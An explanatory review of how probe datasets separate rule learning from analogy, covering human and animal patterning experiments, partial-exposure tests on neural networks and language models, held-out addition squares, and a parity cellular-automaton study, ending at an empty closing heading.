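# Telling rule learning from analogy in neural models: how probe datasets are built and what they have shown

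## Rules, analogy and why ordinary test scores cannot separate them

A neural network is a program that learns from examples. Training adjusts its weights, a large set of numbers, until its outputs fit the examples. Users mostly want the network to answer new cases correctly, which researchers call generalisation. A network can generalise by rule or by analogy. In rule-based generalisation, it relies on the few features that determine the answer, however unusual the case looks otherwise. In analogy, which psychologists also call exemplar-based, similarity-based or feature-based generalisation, it gives the answer that went with similar earlier cases.

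While new cases keep looking like old ones, it hardly matters which of the two is at work. Once they stop, a learner with the rule carries on, and a learner that works by resemblance goes wrong in a direction one can predict. Researchers exploit this with a probe dataset, a test set for which competing accounts of what a model has learned predict different answers. (AI researchers also use "probe" for a small classifier that they train on a network's internal activity, to find out what information is in there. A probe dataset needs only the model's answers.)

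### Two ways to answer a new case

Psychologists argued over this distinction long before anyone applied it to language models, and Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, gave it a usable definition. Suppose a new animal is large, brown and furry, barks and has teeth. A learner with the rule "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" checks only those two properties. The animal either meets the condition or does not, and the rule is more abstract than the animal's description. A learner by analogy remembers particular animals and their labels, finds the one most like the new animal and copies its label. The match is a matter of degree, and the two descriptions compared are equally detailed. The simplest version is the nearest-neighbour learner, a program that gives a new case the answer of the most similar training case.

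Hahn and Chater also pointed out that a nearest-neighbour learner can reproduce any rule R perfectly if its similarity measure is built from R. The measure sets the dissimilarity of two inputs to 0 when R gives the same output for both and to 1 otherwise, and the learner's memory must hold at least one case with each output. The claim that a model answers by resemblance therefore means nothing until researchers specify what counts as resemblance, which they should do before they see the model's answers. Similarly, behaviour that fits a rule is weaker evidence than it seems that the learner represents that rule, since the planets' orbits fit Newton's laws without the planets representing those laws.

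### What a random test set measures

A split is a named part of a dataset, set aside for training or for one kind of test. Researchers usually shuffle all the examples, train the model on most of them and test it on the rest. Every test item is then new to the model, but a high score still doesn't show whether the model learned the rule or relied on analogy.

Suppose a learner must decide whether a whole number from 0 to 999 is 500 or more. It trains on 800 of these numbers, drawn at random, and is tested on the other 200. A nearest-neighbour learner uses no threshold, but almost every test number has a close neighbour in the training set on the same side of 500. It can make mistakes only right beside the boundary, and on average it will score about 99.9 per cent. A learner with the rule scores 100 per cent, which is too close to tell the two apart.

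Suppose the task is instead to say whether each number is odd or even, with the same numbers and the same split. The closest neighbours of a test number have the opposite answer, and at least one of them is in the training set about 96 per cent of the time, so the nearest-neighbour learner's accuracy falls to roughly 4 per cent. Almost every item in this second test is a conflict item, one for which the rule and the most similar known case give different answers. The threshold task has conflict items too, but only among the few numbers next to 500, and a random draw will usually miss them.

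Most tasks set for neural networks resemble the threshold task more than the odd-and-even one, because things that look alike usually belong together. A bigger random test set does not help, because it only measures the same uninformative mixture more precisely. Studies designed to examine generalisation also have this problem. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) argues that behavioural studies of language models commonly leave open several possible sources of success, and diagnose "pattern matching" only after the fact. In neuroscience, Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021), in *How do we generalize?*, likewise warn against inferring a mechanism from a successful judgement.

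### The patterning test

A clear example of a probe dataset comes from experiments on people. In *Feature-Based and Rule-Based Generalization in Human Associative Learning*, Shanks and Darby (1998) had participants predict which foods would give a patient an allergic reaction. Some foods caused a reaction when the patient ate them alone but not together, which psychologists call negative patterning and write as A+, B+, AB−. Other foods caused a reaction together but not alone, which is called positive patterning and written as C−, D−, CD+. Both patterns follow the rule that a pair of foods has the opposite effect of each food alone.

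Participants saw two complete problems of each kind. They also saw four incomplete ones, and the missing pieces became the test.

| Seen in training | New item in the test | Answer by resemblance | Answer by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| I+ and J+ | I and J together | reaction | no reaction |
| M− and N− | M and N together | no reaction | reaction |
| KL− | K alone, L alone | no reaction | reaction |
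| OP+ | O alone, P alone | reaction | no reaction |

If ice cream and jelly each make the patient ill, someone judging by similarity will expect the two together to be dangerous, while someone who has learned the rule will expect them to be safe.

The training items look hard, but they cannot separate rule learning from analogy. Baetu, Burns and colleagues (2018) explain in *Fluid Abilities and Rule Learning* that a learner can master A+, B+, AB− without any rule by treating the pair AB as a separate item with its own outcome. This strategy doesn't work for a pair the learner has never met. Training on both positive and negative patterning also matters, because after negative patterning alone, a learner might expect no reaction to a new pair simply because it resembles earlier pairs that brought none.

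Shanks and Darby found that participants who had mastered the training items tended to follow the rule, while those who had done less well went by resemblance. However, Wills, Graham and colleagues (2011) showed in *Effects of Concurrent Load on Feature- and Rule-based Generalization* that high training accuracy is not a reliable sign of rule learning. They gave 32 students the allergy task and had half of them hold six spoken digits in memory on every trial. They excluded ten students who never reached the required accuracy. Among the rest, final training scores were nearly identical, at 94 per cent correct with the digits and 93 per cent without.

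To score the new items, Wills and colleagues combined the shares of trials on which a participant predicted a reaction:

index = (MN − IJ + mean of K and L − mean of O and P) / 2

The index runs from −1 for pure resemblance to +1 for pure rule-following. Students without the digits averaged +0.65, and students with them averaged −0.33. The second average was not reliably below zero in such a small group, but the gap between the groups was large and appeared again in a second experiment with 148 students. That experiment also traced the effect to the digits during training. The extra load had changed what people learned, but the change was not visible in their training scores.

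Maes, De Filippo and colleagues (2015), in *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans*, taught 24 rats one problem of each kind, using sounds and lights as cues and rewarding lever presses with water. The rats learned both problems. They then learned about two new cues, E and F, and first met the pair EF in the test. None of the 24 rats followed the rule, whereas 26 of 48 people did in a close human version of the experiment.

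The pigeon experiment is more informative because the birds had to choose left or right, so a bird that had learned nothing useful would have scored about 50 per cent. Six pigeons completed it, with Chinese characters as cues. They chose correctly 63 to 81 per cent of the time on familiar items. On new items, scored according to the rule, they were correct only 6 to 38 per cent of the time. These below-chance scores show that the birds had learned something and were consistently choosing by resemblance. Of 25 people who did the same task, 16 followed the rule. Maes and colleagues do not conclude that rats and pigeons cannot learn rules. The animals had seen only one complete example of each problem, or two opposite examples of the rule in all, and about half of human adults fail the test too.

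### One process or two

Many people follow a rule on some trials and resemblance on others. Maes, Vanderoost and colleagues (2017), in *Individual Difference Factors in the Learning and Transfer of Patterning Discriminations*, gave the patterning test to 60 people. On the critical trials, 13 per cent followed the rule every time and 7 per cent followed resemblance every time. The other 80 per cent fell somewhere between. Group averages can hide these differences. In the human version of the rat experiment, the group appeared to generalise by resemblance, although more than half of its members met the criterion for the rule.

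One explanation is that rules and analogy are two ends of a single continuum. On this view, all such judgements compare properties. We call it a rule when one property or a small subset decides the judgement, and overall similarity when most properties count about equally. The proposal drew objections in 2005. Hahn (2005), in *Is this what the debate on rules was about?*, objected that it defines rule use by one of its consequences, namely that few properties matter. Dominey (2005), in *The discontinuity between rules and similarity*, asked for a single mechanism, such as a neural network, that could cover the whole range. Verguts and Fias (2009), in *Similarity and Rules United*, later offered a single network for both, though according to the 2015 animal study it explains rule-like answers only for new pairs, not for the single parts of a known pair.

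Dual-mechanism accounts hold that a learner has two systems, typically a quick one based on similarity and a more effortful one based on rules (Milton, Bealing and colleagues, 2016, *The neural correlates of similarity- and rule-based generalization*). The main evidence is that some conditions impair one kind of learning and spare the other. *Empirical dissociations between rule-based and similarity-based categorization* (Ashby and Casale, 2005) cites an experiment in which a second task raised the training people needed to learn a simple one-feature rule by 350 per cent, but had no significant effect on learning categories that depended on many features together. Delaying feedback by five seconds impaired learning of the many-feature categories but not of the simple rule. Defenders of single-process accounts replied that a distracted learner may just be worse at attending to the right feature,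 and the dispute continues.

A probe dataset can show which features a learner's answers depend on, and how often. A score of 60 per cent on conflict items is therefore a finding in its own right, but it cannot settle whether the learner uses a single process between rules and analogy or alternates between the two.

### From invented words to infants and networks

The method goes back at least to 1958, when the psychologist Jean Berko showed young children a drawing of a birdlike creature called a "wug", then a drawing of two, and asked what they were. Most children said "wugs". They could not have memorised the plural of a nonce word, a word invented for the test, so Berko credited them with a rule. But "wug" sounds like "bug", so they could also have reached "wugs" by analogy. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland made the case for analogy by training a small network to turn English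 verbs into their past tenses. It contained no explicit rules, only weights linking sounds to sounds. After training on 420 verbs, it handled many of 86 new ones, and during training it put regular endings on irregular verbs, as children do. In a 1988 critique, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince pointed to bizarre outputs, such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail", and argued that the childlike errors owed much to an abrupt change in the training list, from ten verbs to all 420. Pinker and others later defended a dual-mechanism account, in which people use a rule for regular verbs and a memory that works by resemblance for irregular ones.

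Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues (1999) took the argument to infants in *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*. Babies heard two minutes of three-syllable strings with one pattern, either ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"), and then strings made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants attended longer to the pattern they had not been trained on. Alhama and Zuidema (2019), in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, recount that the second experiment removed a regularity in the consonants that the babies could have used instead, and the third compared ABB with AAB so that babies could not distinguish the patterns just by detecting a doubled syllable. A standard network that Marcus's team trained on the same strings failed on the new syllables. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*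 (2021) explains that training had never updated the weights attached to words it did not contain. Other modellers soon got networks to respond differently to the two patterns, some by describing syllables through graded sound features, which lets a new syllable resemble an old one. The infant result now looks less secure. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the experiment with 96 babies in four Dutch laboratories, using the original recordings, and found no difference in looking time. They also cite a 2019 analysis of more than 60 related studies that found an overall effect, but also great variation and signs that failed attempts had gone unpublished.

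In discussions of the past-tense debate and the patterning test, "near miss" can mean two things. A near-miss item is a question that differs slightly from a known case in a way that changes the correct answer. Ice cream with jelly is an example, because adding the second food to the first reverses the outcome under the rule. A near-miss error is a wrong answer close to the correct one, such as a long multiplication with a single wrong digit. Test builders choose the near-miss items, but a model can make near-miss errors on any kind of question.

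## Training on some feature combinations and testing on the missing one

The patterning test was made for foods, lights and tones, and the wug test for words. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) introduced a test for any program that sorts things into two categories. They train the program on some combinations of two features and test it on a combination it has not seen.

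In their example, a green object is a "dax" and a purple object is a "fep", whatever its shape. Colour is the discriminant, the feature that determines the answer, and shape is the distractor, which does not affect it. The test item is always a green circle, so the correct answer is always "dax". The three conditions differ only in their training.

| Condition | Training items | Rule learner's answer to the green circle | Exemplar learner's answer |
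|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond = dax, purple circle = fep | dax or fep, depending on the rule it found | dax or fep, equally likely |
| Zero shot | green diamond = dax, purple diamond = fep | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond = dax, purple diamond = fep, purple circle = fep | dax | dax or fep, equally likely |

Under cue conflict, colour and shape predict the label equally well. A rule learner could use either feature, and for an exemplar learner the green circle is equally close to both training items. The answer therefore shows only which feature the learner picks up more easily. Dasgupta and colleagues expect people to answer "fep", because people tend to extend a new name to things of the same shape.

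In the zero-shot condition, the learner has never seen a circle. The rule "green means dax" gives the right answer for the green circle, but so does resemblance, since the circle shares its colour with the dax and nothing with the fep. This condition is a baseline that shows whether the learner can use colour at all when the shape is unfamiliar.

Partial exposure adds a purple circle, which separates the two learners. Diamonds and circles have now both been labelled feps, so a rule learner has direct evidence that shape does not decide the label. The added item makes the task harder for an exemplar learner, because the green circle is now equally close to the green diamond, which shares its colour, and the purple circle, which shares its shape, and these two have different labels. The purple diamond shares neither feature, so it cannot break the tie. Pure analogy therefore predicts a score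 of 50 per cent, rather than the zero it predicted in the patterning test, where resemblance favoured the wrong label.

### Two measures, tried on learners of known type

Dasgupta and colleagues turn the three accuracies on the missing combination into two numbers:

feature-level bias = accuracy under cue conflict − 0.5

exemplar-versus-rule propensity = accuracy in zero shot − accuracy under partial exposure

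Feature-level bias runs from −0.5, when the learner always follows the distractor, to +0.5, when it always follows the discriminant. The extra training item does not affect a rule learner, so its propensity is 0. Larger values mean more reliance on resemblance. The stated upper end is 1, but an exemplar learner that weighs both features equally would fall from 100 per cent to 50, which gives a propensity of 0.5. A learner can exceed 0.5 only if it also favours the distractor.

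To test the second number, they applied it to programs whose way of generalising they already knew. The items were points on a plane, with one coordinate as the discriminant and the other, equally easy to learn, as the distractor. A linear classifier, which can only draw a straight boundary, had a propensity of zero. Adding the product of the two coordinates as a third input let the classifier store particular combinations, and the propensity rose. Adding a penalty for using more inputs brought the propensity back to zero.

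At the other end were Gaussian processes, which predict from similarity to the training cases. Their values were high, and rose when the researchers shortened the distance over which two points count as similar. A neural network with two hidden units fell in between, and wider networks were more exemplar-based.

A small calculation shows why an extra item can hurt a similarity-based learner. Suppose "dax" is coded as +1 and "fep" as −1. Suppose also that two items sharing one feature have similarity *s*, and two sharing neither have similarity *s*², as in these Gaussian processes when the two features are equally far apart. The model's output for a new item is the sum of its similarities to the training items, each multiplied by a weight, with the weights chosen to reproduce the training labels exactly. If *s* = 0.5, the weights in the zero-shot condition are 2 for the green diamond and −2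 for the purple one, so the output for the green circle is 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Partial exposure adds the purple circle. The weights become 2 for the green diamond, −1.67 for the purple diamond and −0.67 for the purple circle, and the output for the green circle falls to 0.25. In general, the output drops from *s* to *s*². It still has the correct sign, but the smaller *s* is, the less noise it takes to reverse it.

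Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, proved that when such similarity-based models, which they call kernel models, are given a trained item with two features, the output is the sum of a value for each feature and a value for that particular pair. A new pair has no pair value, so the model loses any part of the correct answer it stored there, even if it has otherwise extracted the right rule. They call this a memorisation leak, and their theory also captured how several kinds of deep network behaved on tasks that such a sum can solve. A single similarity-based process can therefore produce a score between the rule learner's and the exemplar learner's.

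### Film reviews and faces

With real data, the researchers choose the two features and sort existing examples into the four combinations. For text, Dasgupta and colleagues used film reviews from IMDb. The network had to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and the distractor was the word "film", which occurs in about half of the reviews and equally often in both kinds. If the missing combination is a positive review containing "film", then under partial exposure the network trains on positive reviews without the word and on negative reviews with and without it.

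The experiment used small recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, and kept those that reached 80 per cent accuracy on the training combinations. The networks classified 84 per cent of the held-out reviews correctly in the zero-shot condition, where no training review contained "film", and 30.1 per cent under partial exposure. The propensity is the difference between these accuracies, 0.54.

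But analogy alone does not explain an accuracy as low as 30.1 per cent, since a learner that weighed both features equally would have dropped only from 84 to 50 per cent. The further 20 points reflect a bias towards the easier feature. The cue-conflict score was 19.7 per cent, a feature-level bias of −0.3, which means that the networks learned the presence of one word far more readily than the sentiment of a whole review. In the partial-exposure training set, every review with "film" has the same sentiment, and the test reviews have the opposite one. A network that gives extra weight to the word will therefore get most of the test reviews wrong.

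The cue-conflict score is also a better baseline than 50 per cent for judging how much of a rule the networks had learned. A pure exemplar learner gains nothing from the third combination, so it should score the same under cue conflict and partial exposure. These networks scored about 10 points higher under partial exposure, roughly a sixth of the way from the cue-conflict score to the zero-shot score. They had learned to use sentiment to some extent, but a rule learner would have stayed near 84.

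For images, the team used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "wearing lipstick" or "mouth open". They trained image networks of many sizes on six pairs of attributes. Accuracy under partial exposure was never significantly better than in the zero-shot condition, and for many pairs it was worse. The gap was larger when the distractor was easier to learn than the other attribute. To separate the two effects, they fitted a line relating the propensity to feature-level bias across the six pairs. The line predicts a gap even for a pair with no feature-level bias. Six pairs are not many, but they are better evidence of exemplar-based generalisation than the film reviews, which had only one pair and a strong preference for one of its features.

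Blond men are rare in CelebA, so the partial-exposure condition is a fair imitation of a real dataset. A small network trained on the other three combinations of sex and hair colour correctly classified blond men as male 60.2 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed blond women from the training set, accuracy rose to 75.1 per cent. With hair colour as the label, they removed non-blond men instead, and accuracy rose from 49.8 to 68.2 per cent. In both cases the network did better with fewer kinds of example, even though the removed photographs were consistent with the rule.

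### Is it only correlation?

A simpler explanation may be that the networks are just learning correlations, and the pattern of combinations has no effect of its own. The distractor and the discriminant are correlated in the training data under partial exposure, with a coefficient of 0.58, but not in the zero-shot condition.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested this by building other training sets with the same correlation as the partial-exposure set. In the partial-exposure set, half of the items in one category and none in the other have the distractor feature, which gives a correlation of 0.58. In one of the matched sets, the shares are 82.5 and 25 per cent, which gives the same correlation. After training on the matched sets, the networks' accuracy on the test combination was close to the zero-shot level. The correlation coefficient alone therefore cannot predict how a network will generalise,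 and a developer who rebalances a dataset only to lower it may not get the expected benefit.

If the test combination is absent from training and the categories are the same size, only the partial-exposure proportions give a correlation of 0.58. To match that correlation in any other way, the researchers had to include some examples of the test combination in training. Those examples would also help an exemplar learner, because they would give it close neighbours with the right label. The check therefore rules out correlation as a sufficient explanation of the failure, but the evidence for exemplar-based generalisation has to come from comparing the original conditions.

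### Learning in weights and learning in context

All of these networks stored what they learned about the categories in their weights. A language model can also learn in context, from examples in its prompt, while its weights stay fixed. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used the partial-exposure test on both kinds of learning in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*. They tested transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models.

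They first trained small transformers from scratch on artificial items, each a string of 64 numbers, with 32 for each feature so that neither was easier. To test learning in weights, they kept every item's label fixed throughout training and put only irrelevant examples in the context. These transformers followed the rule every time on the missing combination, in all ten training runs.

The transformers had to learn to consult the context before their learning in context could be tested. They trained on sequences in which the labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so they could answer only by looking at the labelled examples just given. Either a rule or a comparison with the examples would solve these sequences. When tested on sequences with the partial-exposure pattern, the transformers split their answers evenly between the two neighbours' labels. The sequences also contained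 a third label, which the transformers could have given if they had been guessing. They avoided it, so the even split came from resemblance.

The first result is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, where networks that learned in their weights relied on resemblance. Feature preferences cannot fully explain the difference, since the points on the plane had no easier feature either and small networks still showed some exemplar-based generalisation there. Chan and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it means that the results on film reviews and faces do not support a general claim that neural networks generalise by exemplar.

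They then tested language models already trained on large amounts of web text, the largest with 70 billion parameters, or weights. The prompt described coloured shapes with invented names. A red triangle was a "hib" and a blue square a "fep", and the model had to name a blue triangle. With only those two examples, repeated six times, the prompt was a cue-conflict test. Adding a third example made it a partial-exposure test. If a red square was a "hib", colour decided the name and the blue triangle was a "fep". If the red square was a "fep", shape decided the name and the blue triangle was a "hib".

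Chan and colleagues measured how much more often the model followed the deciding feature than it had in the cue-conflict prompt. This accounts for the model's preference for colour, which is the opposite of what people usually show. The 70-billion-parameter model shifted towards the rule for both features. The 7-billion-parameter model shifted less, and the 1-billion-parameter model behaved almost exactly like an exemplar learner.

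Adding layers to the small transformers made no difference, so size alone does not explain why language models behaved differently from transformers trained on artificial items. Once the team had trained a small transformer on sequences that could only be answered by rule, however, it followed rules in context from then on. They suggest that natural language, in which familiar parts recur in new combinations, has a similar effect, but only on large models. The experiment shows that training data can have this effect, but not that natural language caused it in the language models. The team did not test in-weights generalisation in the language models, because that would have meant controlling the training data and training the models again.

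### Newer models in context

Both studies date from 2022, and their models are long out of date. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Learn Rules or Memorize Exemplars?* (2026), the closest recent follow-up, extends similar controlled tests to a different kind of system. It tests six tabular foundation models, which take a table of labelled cases as context and predict the label of a new row. It reports that models with similar accuracy can generalise in substantially different ways, as Wills and colleagues had found with the students in their allergy task.

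For large language models, the newer evidence comes mostly from the number game. Players see a few numbers that belong to a hidden concept and judge which other numbers up to 100 belong to it. After seeing 10, 20 and 40, a player might use a rule ("multiples of ten") or closeness ("numbers around there"). Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave 255 such sets to OpenAI's o1-mini and compared its answers with people's. They fitted a statistical model with a setting for the share of initial weight given to rules rather than to ranges of neighbouring numbers. The best-fitting share was 0.9 for people and 1 (rules only) for o1-mini.

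The statistical model described o1-mini badly, even though that result looks like strong rule-following. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible, the model's predictions were 0.30 away from people's answers and 0.49 away from o1-mini's. Much of the mismatch came from sets with a single number, where o1-mini tended to accept that number and hardly any other. This is neither rule nor analogy, because it barely generalises. Three other language models gave even less systematic answers.

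Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*, ran 258 psychological experiments, including the number game, on 50 models. Given 15, 39 and 35, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 accepted 41 in every run, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd. Only two of eleven people (18 per cent) did. Wu and colleagues chose this item because models and people disagreed sharply on it, so it doesn't show how often they disagree in general. It is also a poor conflict item, because 41 is so close to 39 that a learner using only distance might accept it too. An odd number far from all three examples would separate the two accounts better.

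### Prompting against fine-tuning

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two routes in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash by supplying the same information either in the prompt or by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights. In one test, the model saw sentences that gave a fictional celebrity's name before the description, and then had to pick the name that matched a description. It was nearly always right with the whole dataset in the prompt, but nearly always wrong after fine-tuning, because it chose names that had been the answers to other training sentences, regardless of the question.

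In-context learning also did better on logical deductions about invented words, such as concluding that all troff are yomp if all troff are glon and all glon are yomp. But it helped very little when the data only told the model which larger category a category belonged to, and the model had to infer what followed. Fine-tuning improved greatly once the researchers had the model write out inferences in context and added them to the training data.

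Partial exposure, the test Chan and colleagues used, shows which features decide a category, whereas Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a model can use a stated fact in a new direction. A model could sort objects by a strict colour rule and still fail to reverse a sentence. Lampinen and colleagues' finding that learning is flexible in context and rigid in weights is therefore not the opposite of what Chan and colleagues found, though it may look that way.

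Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on artificial languages, whose grammars define exactly which strings are correct. They tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. The score measured how reliably a model gave correct new strings a higher probability than strings with a single error, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. Fine-tuned models scored above 0.99 after training on 512 strings. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, model-family averages ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. When both methods had the same number of examples, fine-tuning still scored higher in most models.

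The lead disappeared when Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five of the grammar's rules and tested the models on the resulting languages without further training. Both methods did well only on the language closest to the original. Even with the same grammar, in-context scores varied with the symbols used to write the strings, and were worst for symbols the models had rarely seen before. The scores would not depend on the symbols if the models had learned only the grammar.

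None of this settles how language models generalise from their original training, a question Chan and colleagues left open. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) tracks models' behaviour during training and concludes that it fits an abstraction-first account, in which models learn general categories before particular cases. But according to *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026), models that rely only on stored exemplars can mimic abstraction-first learning. If so, the order in which a model acquires abilities is weak evidence that it learns rules, unless an exemplar learner trained on the same data would acquire them in a different order.

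## Removing every similar case from the training data

Partial exposure withholds one combination of features, but the training set still contains close neighbours of the test items. Researchers can also remove these neighbours, or choose a task in which analogy with them gives the wrong answer. Only a learner that works by analogy should then fail.

This test is fair only if all the candidate rules that fit the remaining data give the same answers for the removed cases. Otherwise, even an ideal rule learner has to guess, and a wrong guess is not evidence of analogy.

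### A hole in the addition table

The sums a + b, with both numbers from 0 to 99, form a grid of 10,000 cells. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) removed a square from this grid, from 40 + 40 to 60 + 60, and trained language models on the rest. This design, which they call leave-square-out, removes only 441 sums, but it leaves 50 + 50 eleven cells from the nearest sum in the training set.

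Hu and colleagues mainly used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they fine-tuned to give the answer directly. After training on a random 70 per cent of the grid, it answered all the other sums correctly. After training on everything outside the square, more than 95 per cent of the grid, it still answered correctly near the edges of the square but failed in the middle. They call such a region of failure a hole.

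They found holes wherever they placed the square, and also in four other tasks: addition in base 9, addition with remainders, a simple linear formula, and a word problem about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits. Removing the square makes the numbers from 40 to 60 rarer in training, so they repeated some of the remaining sums until all numbers were equally common, but the hole remained. When the square's sides were 10 instead of 20, GPT-2 answered every removed sum correctly. With sides of 30 and 40, it was less accurate than with 20. A learner that had the rule would be equally accurate at any distance from the nearest training case.

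How the model used the nearby cases is less clear. It cannot have copied the nearest answer, because 50 + 51 and 50 + 50 have different answers. It also was not drawing a straight line between the sums on either side of the square, because that would have given the right answers. For example, halfway between 39 + 50 = 89 and 61 + 50 = 111 is 100, the correct answer to 50 + 50. Hu and colleagues define case-based reasoning as dependence on particular training cases, whatever the model does with them. The holes are good evidence of that dependence, but they do not identify a similarity measure that would predict the model's answers.

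### A missing case or a missing step

Hu and colleagues then trained GPT-2 to write out the addition digit by digit before answering, a technique known as a scratchpad. This helped a lot with the larger squares, where the model now failed only in triangular regions of the square. For example, it could add 42 and 43 but not 47 and 48.

In 47 + 48, the units add up to 15, so the model writes 5 and carries 1, and the tens column becomes 4 + 4 + 1. That step occurs only when both numbers are in the forties and their units add up to at least 10. All 45 such sums lie inside the square, so the model had never seen the step. It had seen 4 + 4 without a carry many times, in the units column of sums like 14 + 24, which is why it got 42 + 43 right. Hu and colleagues concluded that the model succeeds when every step has appeared in training and fails otherwise, and therefore has not learned the rule.

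But someone who does column addition from a memorised table of single-digit sums is also following a rule, and would also get stuck if an entry were missing. Hu and colleagues' definition allows for this. They count a model as rule-based if it needs only a finite set of basic facts that a reasonably sized training set can cover. Column addition needs 200 such facts, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry. The held-out square contains every example of four of them: 4 + 4 + 1, 4 + 5 + 1, 5 + 4 + 1 and 5 + 5 + 1. Hu and colleagues had checked that every symbol in the test still appeared in training, but not that every step did.

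With a scratchpad, the model may fail on the left-out square because it needs similar whole sums, or because it has the column procedure but lacks a few addition facts. One could test this by still leaving out the square but supplying the missing steps in other sums, for instance in the tens column of 147 + 248. If the model then solved the left-out sums, it had lacked only the facts. The errors in direct answers are harder to explain this way, because they become more common farther from the square's edge and do not follow the carries.

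### Giving the model the rule

Hu and colleagues suspected that a scratchpad shows the steps without the reasons for them, so they tried stating the rule. In their method, rule-following fine-tuning, the prompt contains a short program for column addition, and the model learns to quote each line as it executes it and to track the variables. They trained models on numbers of up to five digits and tested them on longer ones.

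Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, reached 91.1 per cent on nine-digit sums, compared with less than 40 per cent after scratchpad training. GPT-3.5 needed only 100 training examples to stay above 95 per cent on twelve-digit sums. The remaining errors were mostly mistakes in handling digits, such as dropping two from the end of a list instead of one. Hu and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Quoting the program line by line mattered most, while taking the program out of the prompt made little difference.

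The researchers supplied the rule at every step of training, so these impressive gains in length show that a model can learn to carry out a stated rule on longer inputs. They don't show whether it can find a rule from examples, which is what the square was designed to test.

### How large must the gap be?

The holes shrank or vanished in models with more prior training. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on base-9 addition, there was no clear hole. A hole appeared when they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, which leaves the rule unchanged. The model's earlier training had evidently prepared it for sums written in digits, perhaps because that training included similar sums. Results from removing a square are therefore weak evidence about a pretrained model if its original training data may have contained the removed cases.

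GPT-3.5, the strongest model Hu and colleagues tested, answered 97.5 per cent of base-9 sums correctly inside a held-out square that took up 18.5 per cent of the grid. After training on a random split, it scored 99.98 per cent. A model that needed nearby cases should have failed on most of the square. Hu and colleagues emphasise the difference between the two scores, because the errors inside the square still form a small hole, and they suggest that stronger models can use more distant cases. That may be right, but it makes the case-based account very hard to refute, because if a useful case can be any distance away, no square is large enough to rule the account out.

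Architecture also matters. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FANformer*, built sine and cosine functions into a transformer so that it could represent repeating patterns more easily, and report that this reduces the holes. Remainders repeat, so for addition with remainders the design may simply start closer to the answer. Hu and colleagues found holes even in small transformers of a kind that earlier researchers, after studying their internal workings, had credited with a systematic method for adding with remainders. Those transformers had scored 100 per cent on random splits. A network can apparently learn a systematic method when its training cases cover the grid evenly but fail to learn it when they leave a gap.

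### A gap that resemblance fills wrongly

In the addition experiments, resemblance gives no clear answer in the middle of the square. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) uses a rule for which resemblance gives a definite answer that is always wrong. The rule is parity, where the output is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Three inputs have eight possible patterns. Suppose the model is never shown the output for 111 during training.

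| Bits that differ from 111 | Patterns | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| none (hidden) | 111 | 1 |
| one | 011, 101, 110 | 0 |
| two | 001, 010, 100 | 1 |
| three | 000 | 0 |

Changing a single bit always changes the parity, so all three nearest neighbours of the hidden pattern have the opposite output, and a nearest-neighbour learner must answer 0. Consulting more neighbours does not help. The nearest five include three votes for 0 and two for 1, and all seven give four votes to three. Nor does weighting the votes. If a neighbour that differs in one, two or three bits has weight *w*₁, *w*₂ or *w*₃, then the votes for the right answer minus the votes for the wrong one come to

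3*w*₂ − 3*w*₁ − *w*₃

which cannot be positive as long as closer neighbours count at least as much as more distant ones. The same holds whichever of the eight patterns is hidden. Gray extends the proof to longer patterns and to several standard methods, including Gaussian processes and decision trees. A similarity measure built from the rule itself, like the one Hahn and Chater described, would still succeed, but building it requires knowing the answer.

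The remaining seven patterns do not determine the eighth either, unless the learner is already biased towards parity over a rule with one exception. Gray therefore gave the model indirect evidence by using parity as the update rule for a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change together. Each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value is the parity of itself and its two neighbours. A small two-layer transformer had to predict four consecutive steps, using its own predictions for each step as the input for the next. Gray left the prediction for a cell out of the training score wherever the hidden pattern occurred.

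Suppose a row reads 0011100, with zeros on either side. The correct next row is 0101010, and its middle cell comes from the hidden pattern 111. If the model wrongly predicts 0 there, the training score does not count that mistake directly. But the model then continues from 0100010, so even if it applies the rest of the rule perfectly, it gets the middle cell and both of its neighbours wrong in the following step. Those three cells count towards the score, so training can correct the original mistake through the later errors it causes.

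Gray checked that this clue is sufficient by treating the output of every hidden cell as an unknown and the later visible cells as equations. One step of the automaton gives no equations for the unknowns, so they are undetermined. With two steps, an average row has about 31 equations for 12.5 unknowns, and the equations had a single solution in every case. The two-step data therefore meet the condition that the data determine the answer, provided the learner looks for one local rule that applies to every cell.

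### How often the transformer succeeded

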